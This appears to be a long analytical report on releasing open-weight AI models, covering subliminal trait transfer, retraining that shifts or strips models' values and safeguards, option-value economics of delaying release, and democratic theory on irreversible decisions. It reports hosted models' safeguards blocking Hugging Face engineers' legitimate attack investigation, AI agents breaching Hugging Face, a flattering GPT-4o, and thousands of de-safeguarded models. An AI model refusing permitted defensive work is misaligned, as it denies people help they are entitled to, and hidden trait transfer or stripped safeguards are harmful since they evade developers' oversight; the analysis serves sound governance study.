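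A trait can even pass between models through data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes experiments on this effect that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told one model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They trained a second model on those numbers, and it sometimes became enthusiastic about cats. If political slant can spread in the same way, a developer could inspect every line of the training data and still pass on a bias.

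Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small Qwen model, and another team found it in a small Google model. It did not appear when the teacher and the student came from different base models, so somebody who trained a Llama model on Qwen's output would be protected, but somebody who trained one Qwen derivative on the output of another would not.

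The 2026 paper's title also attributes the effect to LoRA, a retraining method that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones. If that is correct, the effect is less of a concern for developers who retrain all of a model's weights. The explanation is harder to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not publish how its customers' retraining works, so the researchers concentrated on open-weight models. None of this work measures how often real derivatives acquire traits in this way.

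Retraining can also change a model's values unintentionally. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on left-leaning or right-leaning answers to economics questions, all of them factually defensible and able to pass moderation. The model's answers shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Training on workplace HR policies had a similar effect, and training on food safety made the model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs about health. A clinic or employer that adapts a model for a narrow job may end up with a model whose values neither it nor the original developer chose.

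Researchers disagree about how predictable such shifts are, partly because political slant is hard to measure. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) examined a questionnaire that many studies use to measure models' political slant. Prompt wording and retraining both changed a model's score, but it made no difference whether the retraining data were political. Graham and colleagues, by contrast, found that the direction of the shift followed the data. Tests that count refusals are more trustworthy here, although they don't detect a model that answers every question with the same slant.

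Some initial choices probably last much longer than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from research on data filtering that leaving a whole field of science or engineering out of the training data has durable effects, while filtering for simpler tendencies, such as rudeness or a readiness to refuse, does not. They focus on safety, but the finding is also relevant to contested values. A refusal to discuss an event may be fairly easy to train away, but supplying the books and newspapers missing from the training data is harder. If a model's knowledge of an event comes mostly from one government's press, it may give that government's account even after it is retrained to discuss the event.

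### The freedom to retrain and the means to do it

*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) cites a widely used definition of open-source AI that grants four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. Foster notes that many companies that call their models open grant only some of these freedoms, and attach conditions. Meinhardt and colleagues point out, for example, that Alibaba's licences for the smallest and largest Qwen 2.5 models limited their use to research. The later Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 have licences that allow broad use and modification, so nearly everyone is formally free to change those models' values.

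Few people can afford the hardware to run or retrain a large model. The full R1 1776 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 1.3 terabytes of memory in the 16-bit format that Perplexity published. An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes. CAISI ran its 2026 tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented data-centre chips, and retraining a model takes more computing power than running it. A person with less money can use a compressed copy, but compressing the smaller R1 1776 brought back the censorship that retraining had removed.

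Cost is a much smaller obstacle for small models. Naseh and colleagues changed their Qwen model, which has 7 billion weights, with about 1,000 examples and four data-centre chips. A university department or a small company could do that, and small models account for a large share of downloads. For these models, the reply that anyone can change the values is nearly true if "anyone" means any competent organization rather than any person.

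The skill needed to retrain a model includes knowing that there is something to change. Rager and colleagues had to build a search program to list the topics DeepSeek's model would not discuss, because asking the model to name them did not work. Perplexity had money, engineers and a test designed to detect censorship, and it still served its customers a censored copy. A charity that downloads the same model for its helpline is unlikely to do better.

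Defenders of openness can answer that not everyone has to retrain, because one capable company can do it and publish the result for everyone else to download, as Perplexity did. This is an advantage over hosted models, and it spreads power over values beyond the original developer, though first to organizations that can afford to retrain. People who switched from R1 to R1 1776 exchanged the choices of a company in Hangzhou for those of a company in San Francisco, which picked the 300 subjects and the approved answers and did not disclose its sources. Having several such versions to choose from is better than having one, but whether the ability to switch makes the original choice of values legitimate is a question for democratic theory.

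Users can sometimes retrain hosted models too. OpenAI lets customers retrain some of its models on its servers, which is how Graham and colleagues altered GPT-4.1. Customers don't need their own hardware, but OpenAI decides which models to offer, which data to accept and when to end the service. Someone retraining an open model has more control but needs more resources.

### Who gains and who loses when users remove a value?

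With enough effort, users can remove the safeguards from any open model. Whether this is good depends on who would have benefited from the safeguards.

Removing a restriction often helps the user and harms nobody else. R1's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square protected no reader. In July 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's engineers asked leading hosted models to help analyse the attack. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the safeguards on those models misclassified the investigation as an attempted attack and blocked it. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model run on its own servers.

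Other protections are for people who never use the model. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The option to retrain a model doesn't help the children in these images, who are harmed because other people can change its values. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for versions that no longer refuse requests. Many of their users may only be tired of needless refusals, but the same models are available to people who intend harm.

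The same safeguard can fall into either group depending on who is asking. Refusing to explain how a break-in worked obstructs a defender and may stop an attacker. The provider of a hosted model can try to tell them apart by checking customers' identities or watching for patterns of abuse, but the publisher of an open model has to make one decision for both.

The freedom to retrain a model also does little for outsiders harmed by its original values, because whoever holds the copy decides which faults to fix. Suppose a letting agent uses an open model to rank applicants, and the model marks down people with foreign names. The agent can retrain it but loses nothing by leaving it alone. The applicants have a reason to want the change, but they have no access to the model and probably don't know that the ranking is unfair.

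The objection from retraining is therefore strongest for a contested opinion in a small model that only its owner uses. A determined owner can replace the developer's default, so it is hard to see why the developer should need special public approval for it. The objection is much weaker for the housing association's tenants and the letting agent's applicants, because they live with a default that someone else has kept.

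Some users would remove an open model's refusals soon after publication, even if a public consultation had spent months agreeing on them. The developer's decisions about what to leave out of the training data and whether to publish the weights would last longer, so those decisions need the scrutiny when the aim is to protect third parties.

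## When does the chance to learn more justify waiting before release?

A developer that is unsure how its model's values will work out in practice can host the model for some months, watch what happens, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Economists have studied when this kind of waiting is worthwhile, and their work is the main support for the claim that a choice people can reopen is worth more while they are still learning (premise 3). Waiting is worthwhile only under certain conditions, which are hard to meet when the dispute is moral or when a rival is about to publish.

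### The argument from undeveloped land

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a society should decide whether to develop a wild area without knowing how much people will value it later. Claude Henry published a closely related argument in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduced the problem to two periods and one tract of land, which a planner can preserve or develop in each period. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. The planner does not know at first what the land will be worth if preserved or if developed, but learns this when the second period begins.

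A conventional cost-benefit analysis replaces the unknown future values with their averages and picks the better option now. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, have done this. It leaves out that a planner who preserves the land can choose again later, when she will know more. She can build if the land turns out to be ordinary and leave it alone if it turns out to be precious. On average, picking the best option in each case is at least as good as picking one option for all cases. The difference is called option value, and it does not depend on the planner disliking risk.

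Publishing weights resembles building on the land. A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time, but a published model has no "undo" function, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* puts it. Developers already keep the choice open by waiting before they publish weights, though for very different lengths of time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* records that OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot AI began hosting its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later.

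### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and counts the benefits and harms to everyone affected over two years, in invented units. Publishing now brings a benefit of 10 in the first year, because people can run the model privately and adapt it. In the second year, the model turns out well with probability 0.7, for a benefit of 20, or badly with probability 0.3, for a harm of 30. In the bad case, thousands of clinics might have adopted a copy that steers patients on a question they should decide for themselves.

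Hosting yields only 4 in the first year, but the developer learns which case holds before deciding whether to publish. In the bad case the developer withdraws the model, and the second year counts as zero.

| Choice | First year | Second year, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5 | 15 |
| Host first, learn the case, publish only if it is good | 4 | 0.7 × 20 = 14 | 18 |
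| Host first, learn nothing, then publish | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Hosting first is better by 3. Learning which case holds raises the second year from 5 to 14, so the option value is 9, but the developer gives up 6 in the first year. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two measures that are both called option value. One is the value of learning for somebody who has already kept the choice open, which is 9 here. The other is the net value of keeping it open, which is 3 here and is the number a developer needs when deciding whether to wait.

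The result depends heavily on how likely the bad case is. If its probability is 0.1, publishing now yields 25 and hosting first yields 22. The two are equal at a probability of 0.2. A developer that is confident in its model can therefore accept the argument and still publish now. Critics who want it to wait have to show that its confidence is misplaced.

### Conditions under which waiting fails

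Waiting is least justified when nothing can be learned from it, because, as Fisher notes, postponing the decision then gains nothing. Suppose hosting reveals the answer only with probability q. If it doesn't, the developer has to guess, and publishing is still the better guess, for a total of 9. Waiting is then worth 9 + 9q on average, which exceeds 15 only if q is above two thirds.

The developer must also be willing to act on what it learns. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies deciding when to adopt AI. A company can deploy at once, run a limited pilot or wait, and only the pilot teaches it anything about how the technology works in its own organization. The paper repeats a warning from earlier research that a staged decision is a real option only if the company could still decide either way at the later stage. Hosting a model before releasing its weights is like running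 the pilot, but a developer that has promised its investors open weights by a fixed date has already committed to the release, whatever it learns in the meantime.

Delay can also cause permanent losses. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, points out that both the costs of an investment or policy and the damage it prevents can be irreversible. A fishing fleet, for instance, is hard to convert to other uses. Robert Pindyck has made a similar point about environmental policy, which prevents some irreversible damage but commits society to costs it cannot recover. A year's delay in releasing an AI model might lead hospitals that cannot send patient data to an outside company to build their systems around a competitor's model and never switch. If that lowered the good case in the example from 20 to 12, hosting first would yield 12.4 and no longer be the best choice. The same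 is true whenever delay reduces the good case's value by more than about a fifth.

The simplest model also assumes an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the model's conclusions need to change when a planner can develop part of the land. Larry Epstein, Alistair and David Ulph, and Christian Gollier and his co-authors studied choices of degree, such as how much to pollute or consume. They showed that expecting better information can justify committing either more or less today, depending on how harms build up and how people weigh risks. Committing more can make sense because someone who expects to learn soon can also expect to adjust soon. A developer might publish a small version of its model first, and the faster it expects to learn from that step, the larger the step can reasonably be. Each step is still irreversible,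 and a small model can carry the same disputed values as a large one.

### Economic models of AI adoption and release

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, every sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have already switched cannot go back. They give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. The more capable the new technology is, the more damage its harmful uses do. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming.

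The best policy in this model is to adopt the new technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20 per cent chance of disaster and a 50 per cent chance that a sector cannot switch back. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to happen. When the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

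Faster progress calls for slower adoption in this case partly because the potential damage grows faster too. A short delay also gives up a smaller share of the total gain, because more of that gain lies far in the future. When the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster progress instead calls for faster adoption. Someone who thinks an AI model's contested values do modest harm could use the same economic model to argue for faster adoption.

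People learn very slowly in this illustration. Under its formula, one year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one from 20 per cent to about 19, and 20 such years lower it to about 8. If contested values cause harm at a similar pace, a few months of hosting would hardly change anyone's estimate, and q in the worked example would be close to zero.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the speed of learning does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach people about misuse, which would favour trying a technology in a few places first. Early adoption seems likely to have this effect for AI models, because a developer can hardly discover how a model affects tenants or patients while nobody uses it. If so, developers would learn much more from hosting a model widely than from keeping it in the laboratory.

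Under one of their proposals, a regulator could forbid the most sensitive sectors to use the technology until the risk looked low, while everyone else adopted it freely, so nobody would have to withhold it. This could be done with published weights too, since a regulator can supervise a hospital much more easily than it can trace a file.

In the model, private companies tend to adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also try to learn the wrong things. In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) models AI companies that stay quiet for long periods, then issue bursts of reversible patches and, more rarely, make changes that are harder to reverse. They time these moves as their reputation develops, and a buyer adopts once public belief passes a threshold. Such a company has good reason to learn what its customers think, but less reason to learn what happens to the people its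 customers use its AI on.

Two papers from July 2026 directly model the release of AI models, although both focus on security. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, withholding a model delays only people who cannot get a comparable one elsewhere. Under the baseline assumptions, well-resourced attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after about 1.43, so permanent withholding gives the attackers a head start. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to give the model to selected defenders first and publish it 1.72 years later. Publishing immediately with safeguards is nearly as good, and permanent hosting is much worse. The author cautions against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum allowed in the analysis.

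The ranking of release options changes with the model's assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing immediately with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent, a defenders-first period in 31.3 per cent and permanent controlled access in 18.3 per cent. The share for controlled access rose to 32.3 per cent with a wider range of assumptions and fell to 7.7 per cent with a narrower one. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. Nobody has yet measured the main inputs, such as how long different groups need to find a substitute. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what a developer would need to know than for choosing a release option.

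*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares public release with early release to defenders for successive models, including Anthropic's step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. Releasing to defenders first leaves attackers one generation behind. The benefit depends on how much the new model improves on the one attackers already have, not on its absolute capability. Delaying the public release of a very capable model would therefore bring little benefit if it hardly improves on its published predecessor.

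### What can hosting teach about values?

A developer can learn a good deal about how its model behaves by hosting it, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Hosting it first might also reveal faults that the developer's tests missed, such as the gap CAISI found between Kimi K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese and in English.

It reveals much less about what happens after publication, when people can retrain the model and run it unobserved. A developer can partly make up for this by attacking its own model. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks before releasing it in 2025, and judged that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. A developer could test values the same way, by asking several outside groups to retrain the model for ordinary jobs and checking which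 of its original tendencies survived.

Testing can't settle some disputes, because nobody can settle them by proof (premise 1). Sherman, writing about moral disagreement, observes that policy debates mix questions about economics and human nature with questions about rights and what people should aim for. A model's treatment of euthanasia raises both kinds. Logs might show that it mentions hospice care less often to users who say they are poor, which almost everyone would call a fault, but they couldn't show whether it should present assisted dying as a legitimate choice.

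In the worked example, the good and bad cases were two possibilities, and the developer learned which was true by hosting the model. In a moral dispute, they may be two groups of people. Seven in ten might value the published model at 20 while three in ten value it at minus 30, and a year of hosting might change neither group's view. The developer would then learn nothing by waiting, so q is zero and waiting yields 9. The total of 15 for publishing now is also suspect, because it assumes that the majority's gain can make up for the minority's loss, which the minority may reject.

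People change their minds about moral questions, sometimes because they learn that a factual belief was wrong and sometimes because they hear a better argument. A hosted period can also show who objects, how strongly and why. But the developer has to ask, because users' conversations with a chatbot are a poor record of what people think it should do, and they leave out everyone who never uses it. Waiting is therefore worth more in a moral dispute if the developer spends the time consulting people. Collecting only usage data will teach the developer more about the factual part of the dispute but may not help settle the rest.

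### The unilateralist's curse

A careful developer may wait and still find that another company has published a similar model. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects everybody. Each actor estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm, and the one who most overestimates the benefit is likely to go ahead. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits imported into Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm.

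The probability that at least one actor wrongly judges a harmful step acceptable and takes it grows quickly with the number of actors, even if none of them is reckless or selfish. If each of N actors has an independent probability p of making this mistake, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a 10 per cent chance each, that is about 65 per cent for ten developers and about 88 per cent for twenty. The problem is milder for steps that people can undo.

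The 65 per cent figure depends on the errors being independent. Developers who rely on the same safety tests will tend to miss the same faults. If they all erred together or not at all, the chance would be 10 per cent again. Real developers probably fall between these extremes, so the calculation is a more reliable guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They suggest several ways to follow it, such as sharing evidence and reasoning before acting. If that is impractical, each actor can allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic of the group, as a sensible bidder at an auction allows for the possibility that winning means having overpaid. In one version of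 their model, each of two actors should proceed only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54 times the typical estimation error. With four actors, the estimate must exceed the typical error itself.

They can also defer to the group, for instance by holding a majority vote among everyone able to take the step, or by imagining how such a vote would go. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A developer could remain convinced its model was safe to publish, say so publicly and still hold it back.

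A vote among developers would help correct their errors but do little to make the result legitimate. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of three actors favour a step that almost all of the millions it would affect oppose, and they suggest that a wider vote might be morally preferable. They also note that a vote limited to those able to act excludes anyone who chose not to acquire that ability. In AI, a company that refused to build large models because it thought them harmful would have no vote on whether to publish one.

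One of the main objections to the principle comes from the people who proposed it, who note that much of what is now regarded as progress began with individuals acting against the views of their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, would probably have kept them secret if he had followed the majority of those with access. Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good*, argues that individuals acting alone have done far more good than harm in most areas, and that social pressure, punishment and loyalty already discourage them enough. He thinks opponents of an action should argue from its specific harms. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform by instinct to about the right degree, in which case a deliberate rule would make them too cautious.

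Bostrom and colleagues reply that a general tendency to conform may offset the curse in some fields but not others. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, suggests how to tell these fields apart. A researcher who finds a promising drug should usually pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because later trials are designed to catch them. The curse matters more for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong adds that a new technology poses little risk if its manufacturer can control any problem that appears, or a regulator can quickly deal with it. The provider of a hosted model often has that control, but a developer that publishes the weights gives it up, so the curse is a stronger reason for caution when publishing weights.

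A comment under Hornbein's post points out that the curse assumes all the actors want the same thing and disagree only because some have misjudged the consequences. But a company that publishes a model with permissive answers about drugs, against the wishes of nine others, may have predicted the effects correctly and approve of them. The 10 per cent chance of error then does not apply. The calculation therefore supports restraint where developers could be wrong about a fact, such as whether safeguards survive retraining, but gives little guidance where they disagree about what a model should value.

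Even a vote might not favour restraint. CBS News reported that in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. The letter defended open weights in general, not any particular model, and many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. Still, a cautious developer that asked how its peers would vote could easily conclude that they would favour publication.

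### How much does one developer's restraint preserve?

In the worked example, waiting was valuable because the developer could prevent the bad case by not publishing. But according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), malicious users can turn to an equally capable model if even one other developer releases it without restrictions. If a rival is certain to publish an equivalent model, the second year yields 5 whatever the first developer learns, so waiting gives 4 + 5 = 9, compared with 15 for publishing now.

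Recent events suggest that this is a realistic worry. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for additional safety tests. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Özcan and colleagues. Releases came even faster in July 2026. Discussing a podcast, Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the field closely, wrote that Kimi K3 had shown that open models could compete with the leading closed ones. Another open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, was released within days of that podcast. Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3, said that the model still trailed the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beat some closed models in certain categories.

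In July 2026 figures cited by *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. It had estimated a gap of six to ten months in tests between January and September 2025. The developer of the world's best model might therefore preserve the choice for around half a year by withholding its weights, at least for capabilities like these. Withholding would preserve very little if the model only matched what is already available.

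Withholding a model can matter even when rivals have released theirs, because people may not be able to run the alternatives. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, so a clinic or a charity cannot easily use it in place of a small model that runs on an office computer. Withholding a small, convenient model could therefore matter more than its modest capabilities suggest, provided that other small models are not as good.

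A delay may also help people prepare for a release that nobody can prevent, but only if they can prepare quickly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives an example in which selected defenders have a year's head start. They need two years on average to put protection in place, while attackers find a substitute in three months on average. A defender has about an 11 per cent chance of being ready in time, and even an unlimited head start would not raise that above one in nine (11.1 per cent). For disputes about values, preparation might mean an independent audit of the model's political answers, or an alternative version that clinics could adopt on the day of publication.

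The objection that rivals will release anyway is also weaker for values than for dangerous capabilities. If two models can both write malicious software, withholding one does little to stop a criminal, who can use the other. But two equally capable models may answer questions about euthanasia or Taiwan quite differently. A rival's release therefore does not spread the first developer's choices, though it may make the rival's choices the default. A developer that holds back its model because its values are contested may find that a thousand clinics have adopted a rival model with values that are just as contested and that nobody outside the rival company has examined. How much waiting achieves then depends on which model would have done more harm, and the developer is not an impartial judge of that.

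The prediction that somebody else will publish anyway can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two developers both face the payoffs in the worked example. Publishing is worth 15 to each, whatever the other does, while waiting is worth 18 if the other waits and 9 if the other publishes. Each therefore does better by waiting if it is sure the other will wait, and by publishing if it is sure the other will publish. If the other publishes with probability r, waiting is worth 18 − 9r, which is more than 15 only if r is below one third. If each developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will publish, waiting is worth 13.5, so both publish, although both would have done better if they had both waited.

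## Why might a decision that cannot be undone need wider agreement?

A developer can learn more about its model by waiting, but waiting does not give people who dislike the model's values a reason to accept them. The democratic argument is meant to provide that reason. On this argument, people who lose a contested decision have more reason to accept it if they can reopen it later (premise 2), so a decision that nobody can reopen needs something extra, such as a larger majority. Political theorists developed this argument for parliaments and electorates, and it is not obvious that it applies to a company publishing a file.

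### Why would a minority obey?

The sociologist Georg Simmel wondered why a minority submits to a vote when nobody is forcing it to. According to Urfalino's *The Conditions for Majoritarian Obligation*, Simmel thought the majority appears as "the natural representative of the totality", so a minority that obeys it is obeying the group as a whole, not yielding to greater numbers or strength. Urfalino doubts that this really answers the question, though Simmel's explanation does not depend on the minority expecting to win a later vote.

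That idea came later, from theorists who considered that people change their minds. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen imagined a proposal that needs 70 per cent of the votes and only just gets them. One of its supporters then regrets his vote. If repeal also needs 70 per cent, he has to win over 40 per cent of the members in addition to the 30 per cent who originally opposed the proposal. If repeal needs a simple majority, he has to win over only 20 per cent. Kelsen concluded that simple majority rule keeps the group's decision closest to what its members currently want, and the American political scientist Douglas Rae later proved this mathematically.

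Bernard Manin, a French political theorist, argued that debate gives the losers of a vote a standing they would not otherwise have, because they have made their case and can remind the winners that another view might have prevailed and may do so soon. For Manin, the chance to repeat the vote is part of what justifies majority rule. Bangert (2020), in *Democratic majority principle in trouble?*, finds a similar idea in the philosopher John Rawls, for whom the losers accept the framework because they may form a majority of their own and change the law.

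The political scientist Adam Przeworski wrote in 1991 that the essential feature of democracy is that "nothing is decided definitively". Andrae thinks this remark is meaningful only if people can both change a decision and undo its consequences. If a town council votes to fell an ancient wood, opponents may win the next election and repeal the decision, but they will not get the wood back.

Frequent reversals can also weaken a decision's authority. Urfalino describes how the Regents, who govern the University of California, voted repeatedly on whether professors had to swear that they were not Communists. In July 1950 the oath's opponents won by 10 votes to 9. In August its supporters won by 12 to 10 and dismissed 31 professors who had refused to take it. The result depended heavily on which Regents turned up. A court overturned the dismissals in April 1951, and that autumn the Regents dropped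 the oath. Urfalino concludes that a vote stops creating an obligation if yesterday's minority can systematically overturn it today. Losers therefore need a real chance to reopen a decision after further debate, but not at every meeting.

### Nuclear power, armaments and the limits of majority rule

Claus Offe, a West German political scientist, applied this reasoning to nuclear power and armaments in his 1983 essay "Political Legitimation through Majority Rule?". A German version appeared in 1984 in *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the Limits of Majority Democracy"), which he edited with Bernd Guggenberger. West Germans were then divided over nuclear power stations and the stationing of new American missiles. Opponents of nuclear power could hope to win an election and close the power stations, but the radioactive waste would remain. In a passage that Andrae quotes, Offe wrote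 that the waste would determine the living conditions of future generations for thousands of years, literally as a fact of nature. He saw military and armaments decisions similarly.

Offe explains, in an essay reprinted in *Herausforderungen der Demokratie* (2003), that the justification for a political institution's rules includes assumptions about the society in which it operates. If those assumptions turn out to be false, people have less reason to treat the rules as binding. Majority rule is justified partly by the assumption that today's losers can undo what the winners do. Where they cannot, they have lost one reason to obey, although they may still have others, such as having had a fair hearing.

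Reviewing *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, Chaloupek (2004) picks out two conditions the essay sets for majority rule besides reversibility. Majorities can decide legitimately only within a secure legal framework that they cannot vote to change. Voters must also see themselves as members of one national community with a shared fate. Where they don't, defeated groups may secede or reject the result as fraudulent.

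Offe's proposed remedies include federal procedures, moving decisions to a higher or lower level of government, and more proportional representation. He also suggests letting people vote on when to hold a vote and on whether to settle a question by voting at all. Chaloupek finds this last suggestion vague and not very convincing. These remedies change who decides and on what terms, but they do not necessarily require a larger majority.

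Andrae turned the worry into two theses. The first is that political decisions tend to be more rational when their consequences have to be reversible. He calls a decision rational if its means suit well-considered ends and people reach it through a good process, in which they admit they may be wrong and let others test their claims. He draws on the American pragmatists Charles Sanders Peirce and John Dewey, who saw inquiry as a process of correcting mistakes, and he describes democracy as a continuing experiment in solving problems.

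Andrae's second thesis is that majority decisions have a higher democratic quality when their consequences are reversible, because a people changes over time. Those who vote today may narrow the choices of those who come after them, so he imagines a vote in which everyone alive now or yet to be born takes part.

The first thesis applies more easily to AI than the second. A company can make a mistake just as a parliament can, and it can correct the mistake more easily if it has kept control of the model. The second thesis is about majority decisions, and a developer's release isn't one. Neither thesis establishes how many people have to agree, and under Andrae's working definition of democracy, the size of the required majority is unimportant.

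The first thesis also has exceptions, since some commitments are valuable because they are hard to reverse. Andrae notes that politicians sometimes advertise irreversibility as a virtue. In 2012, during the euro crisis, the president of the European Central Bank declared the euro irreversible. People who keep their savings in a currency have good reason to want it to last. Similarly, some users value open-weight models because nobody can take away a model they have come to rely on.

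### From irreversibility to a larger majority

The usual argument for a higher voting threshold comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared two kinds of cost. External costs are what a decision imposes on people who did not agree to it. They fall as more people have to agree and reach zero when everybody must. Decision-making costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement. They rise as more people have to agree, steeply towards the end because the last few can hold out for concessions. The best rule has the lowest total of the two, so a group should require broader agreement for decisions that could hurt the losers more.

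Irreversibility matters here because it prolongs the losses from being outvoted. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an outvoted member loses 10 units a year, and that each member loses 100 × k² units in reaching a decision that a share k of members must agree to. Suppose also that each member's chance of being outvoted is 1 − k, which is a half under simple majority rule and a quarter under a three-quarters rule. Each member's expected total loss from a decision that lasts T years is then 10 × T × (1 − k) + 100 × k².

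| Share who must agree | Undone after 10 years | Undone after 15 years | Undone after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 75 | 100 | 125 |
| Three quarters | 81 | 94 | 106 |
| Everyone | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If a later majority can undo the decision after ten years, simple majority rule is best. If the decision lasts fifteen years, the three-quarters rule is best, and if it lasts twenty, unanimity is best. The points at which the best rule changes depend on the invented numbers, but whatever the numbers, the longer the losers have to live with a decision, the more effort it is worth making to have fewer of them.

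Kelsen's defence of simple majority rule also weakens when a decision is irreversible. He favoured a low threshold partly because it makes it easier for people to change a decision they regret, but they gain little from an easy repeal if they cannot undo the consequences. This objection applies only to the irreversible step. A group that decides against felling a wood can reconsider at its next meeting, and a developer that keeps its model hosted can still publish it next month. A group could therefore require a large majority for the irreversible step and a simple majority for everything else.

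Sartori (1975), in *Will Democracy Kill Democracy?*, builds on Buchanan and Tullock but is more concerned with people who have no part in the decision. Members who vote and lose have at least taken part, whereas outsiders only receive the result. He calls what outsiders face an external risk because the decision may help or harm them. In his example, a community of a hundred people could let one, ten or all of them decide. Letting one person decide takes no time or effort but carries the greatest external risk. Letting all hundred decide removes that risk but takes the most effort.

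When ten people decide for a hundred, the risk to the other ninety falls steeply, with little extra time and effort, if the hundred chose the ten and can hold them responsible. If the ten appointed themselves, the ninety may be hardly better off than under one ruler. Sartori therefore holds that how a group chooses its deciders protects outsiders more than the number of deciders or the voting rule does. A company whose ten directors must agree unanimously before it publishes a model has a very high threshold, but it gives no one outside the boardroom a say.

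### Objections to a higher threshold

A higher threshold makes it easier to block a decision, and blocking can do lasting harm too. Pasquino (2011), in *The Nature and Limits of the Majority Principle*, describes unanimity as a rule more for preventing things than for doing them, because each member can veto any change. Under a two-thirds rule, just over a third of the members can still block one.

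Keeping things as they are may be the irreversible choice. Bangert's example is German transport policy, which he considers so one-sided that the system can now hardly respond to climate change, noise or the shortage of space in cities. A two-thirds requirement for changing course would have protected the policy that was closing off the alternatives. The table includes only the harm that decisions do, not the harm of failing to make them. At fifteen years, the three-quarters rule beats simple majority rule by only about 6 units. If each member lost more than that because the higher threshold blocked good proposals, simple majority rule would be better.

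Supporters of a higher threshold can reply that it should apply to whichever option people cannot undo, even if that option is to carry on as before. This works when only one option is irreversible, but when both are, a high threshold favours whatever the group is already doing. In AI, this would often favour companies that keep their weights private, since anyone proposing to publish would need a large majority and the companies could carry on without one.

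Another difficulty is that much ordinary legislation has lasting effects. Andrae's sources list Margaret Thatcher's reforms in Britain, the settlement policies of Israel's Likud governments, and a 1976 West German law that gave workers a larger role in running big companies. Wars are the extreme case, because deaths cannot be reversed. If every such decision needed a supermajority, simple majorities would have little left to decide. Andrae expects the problem to grow, because as societies become more complex, each decision affects more parts of them at once and becomes harder to reverse.

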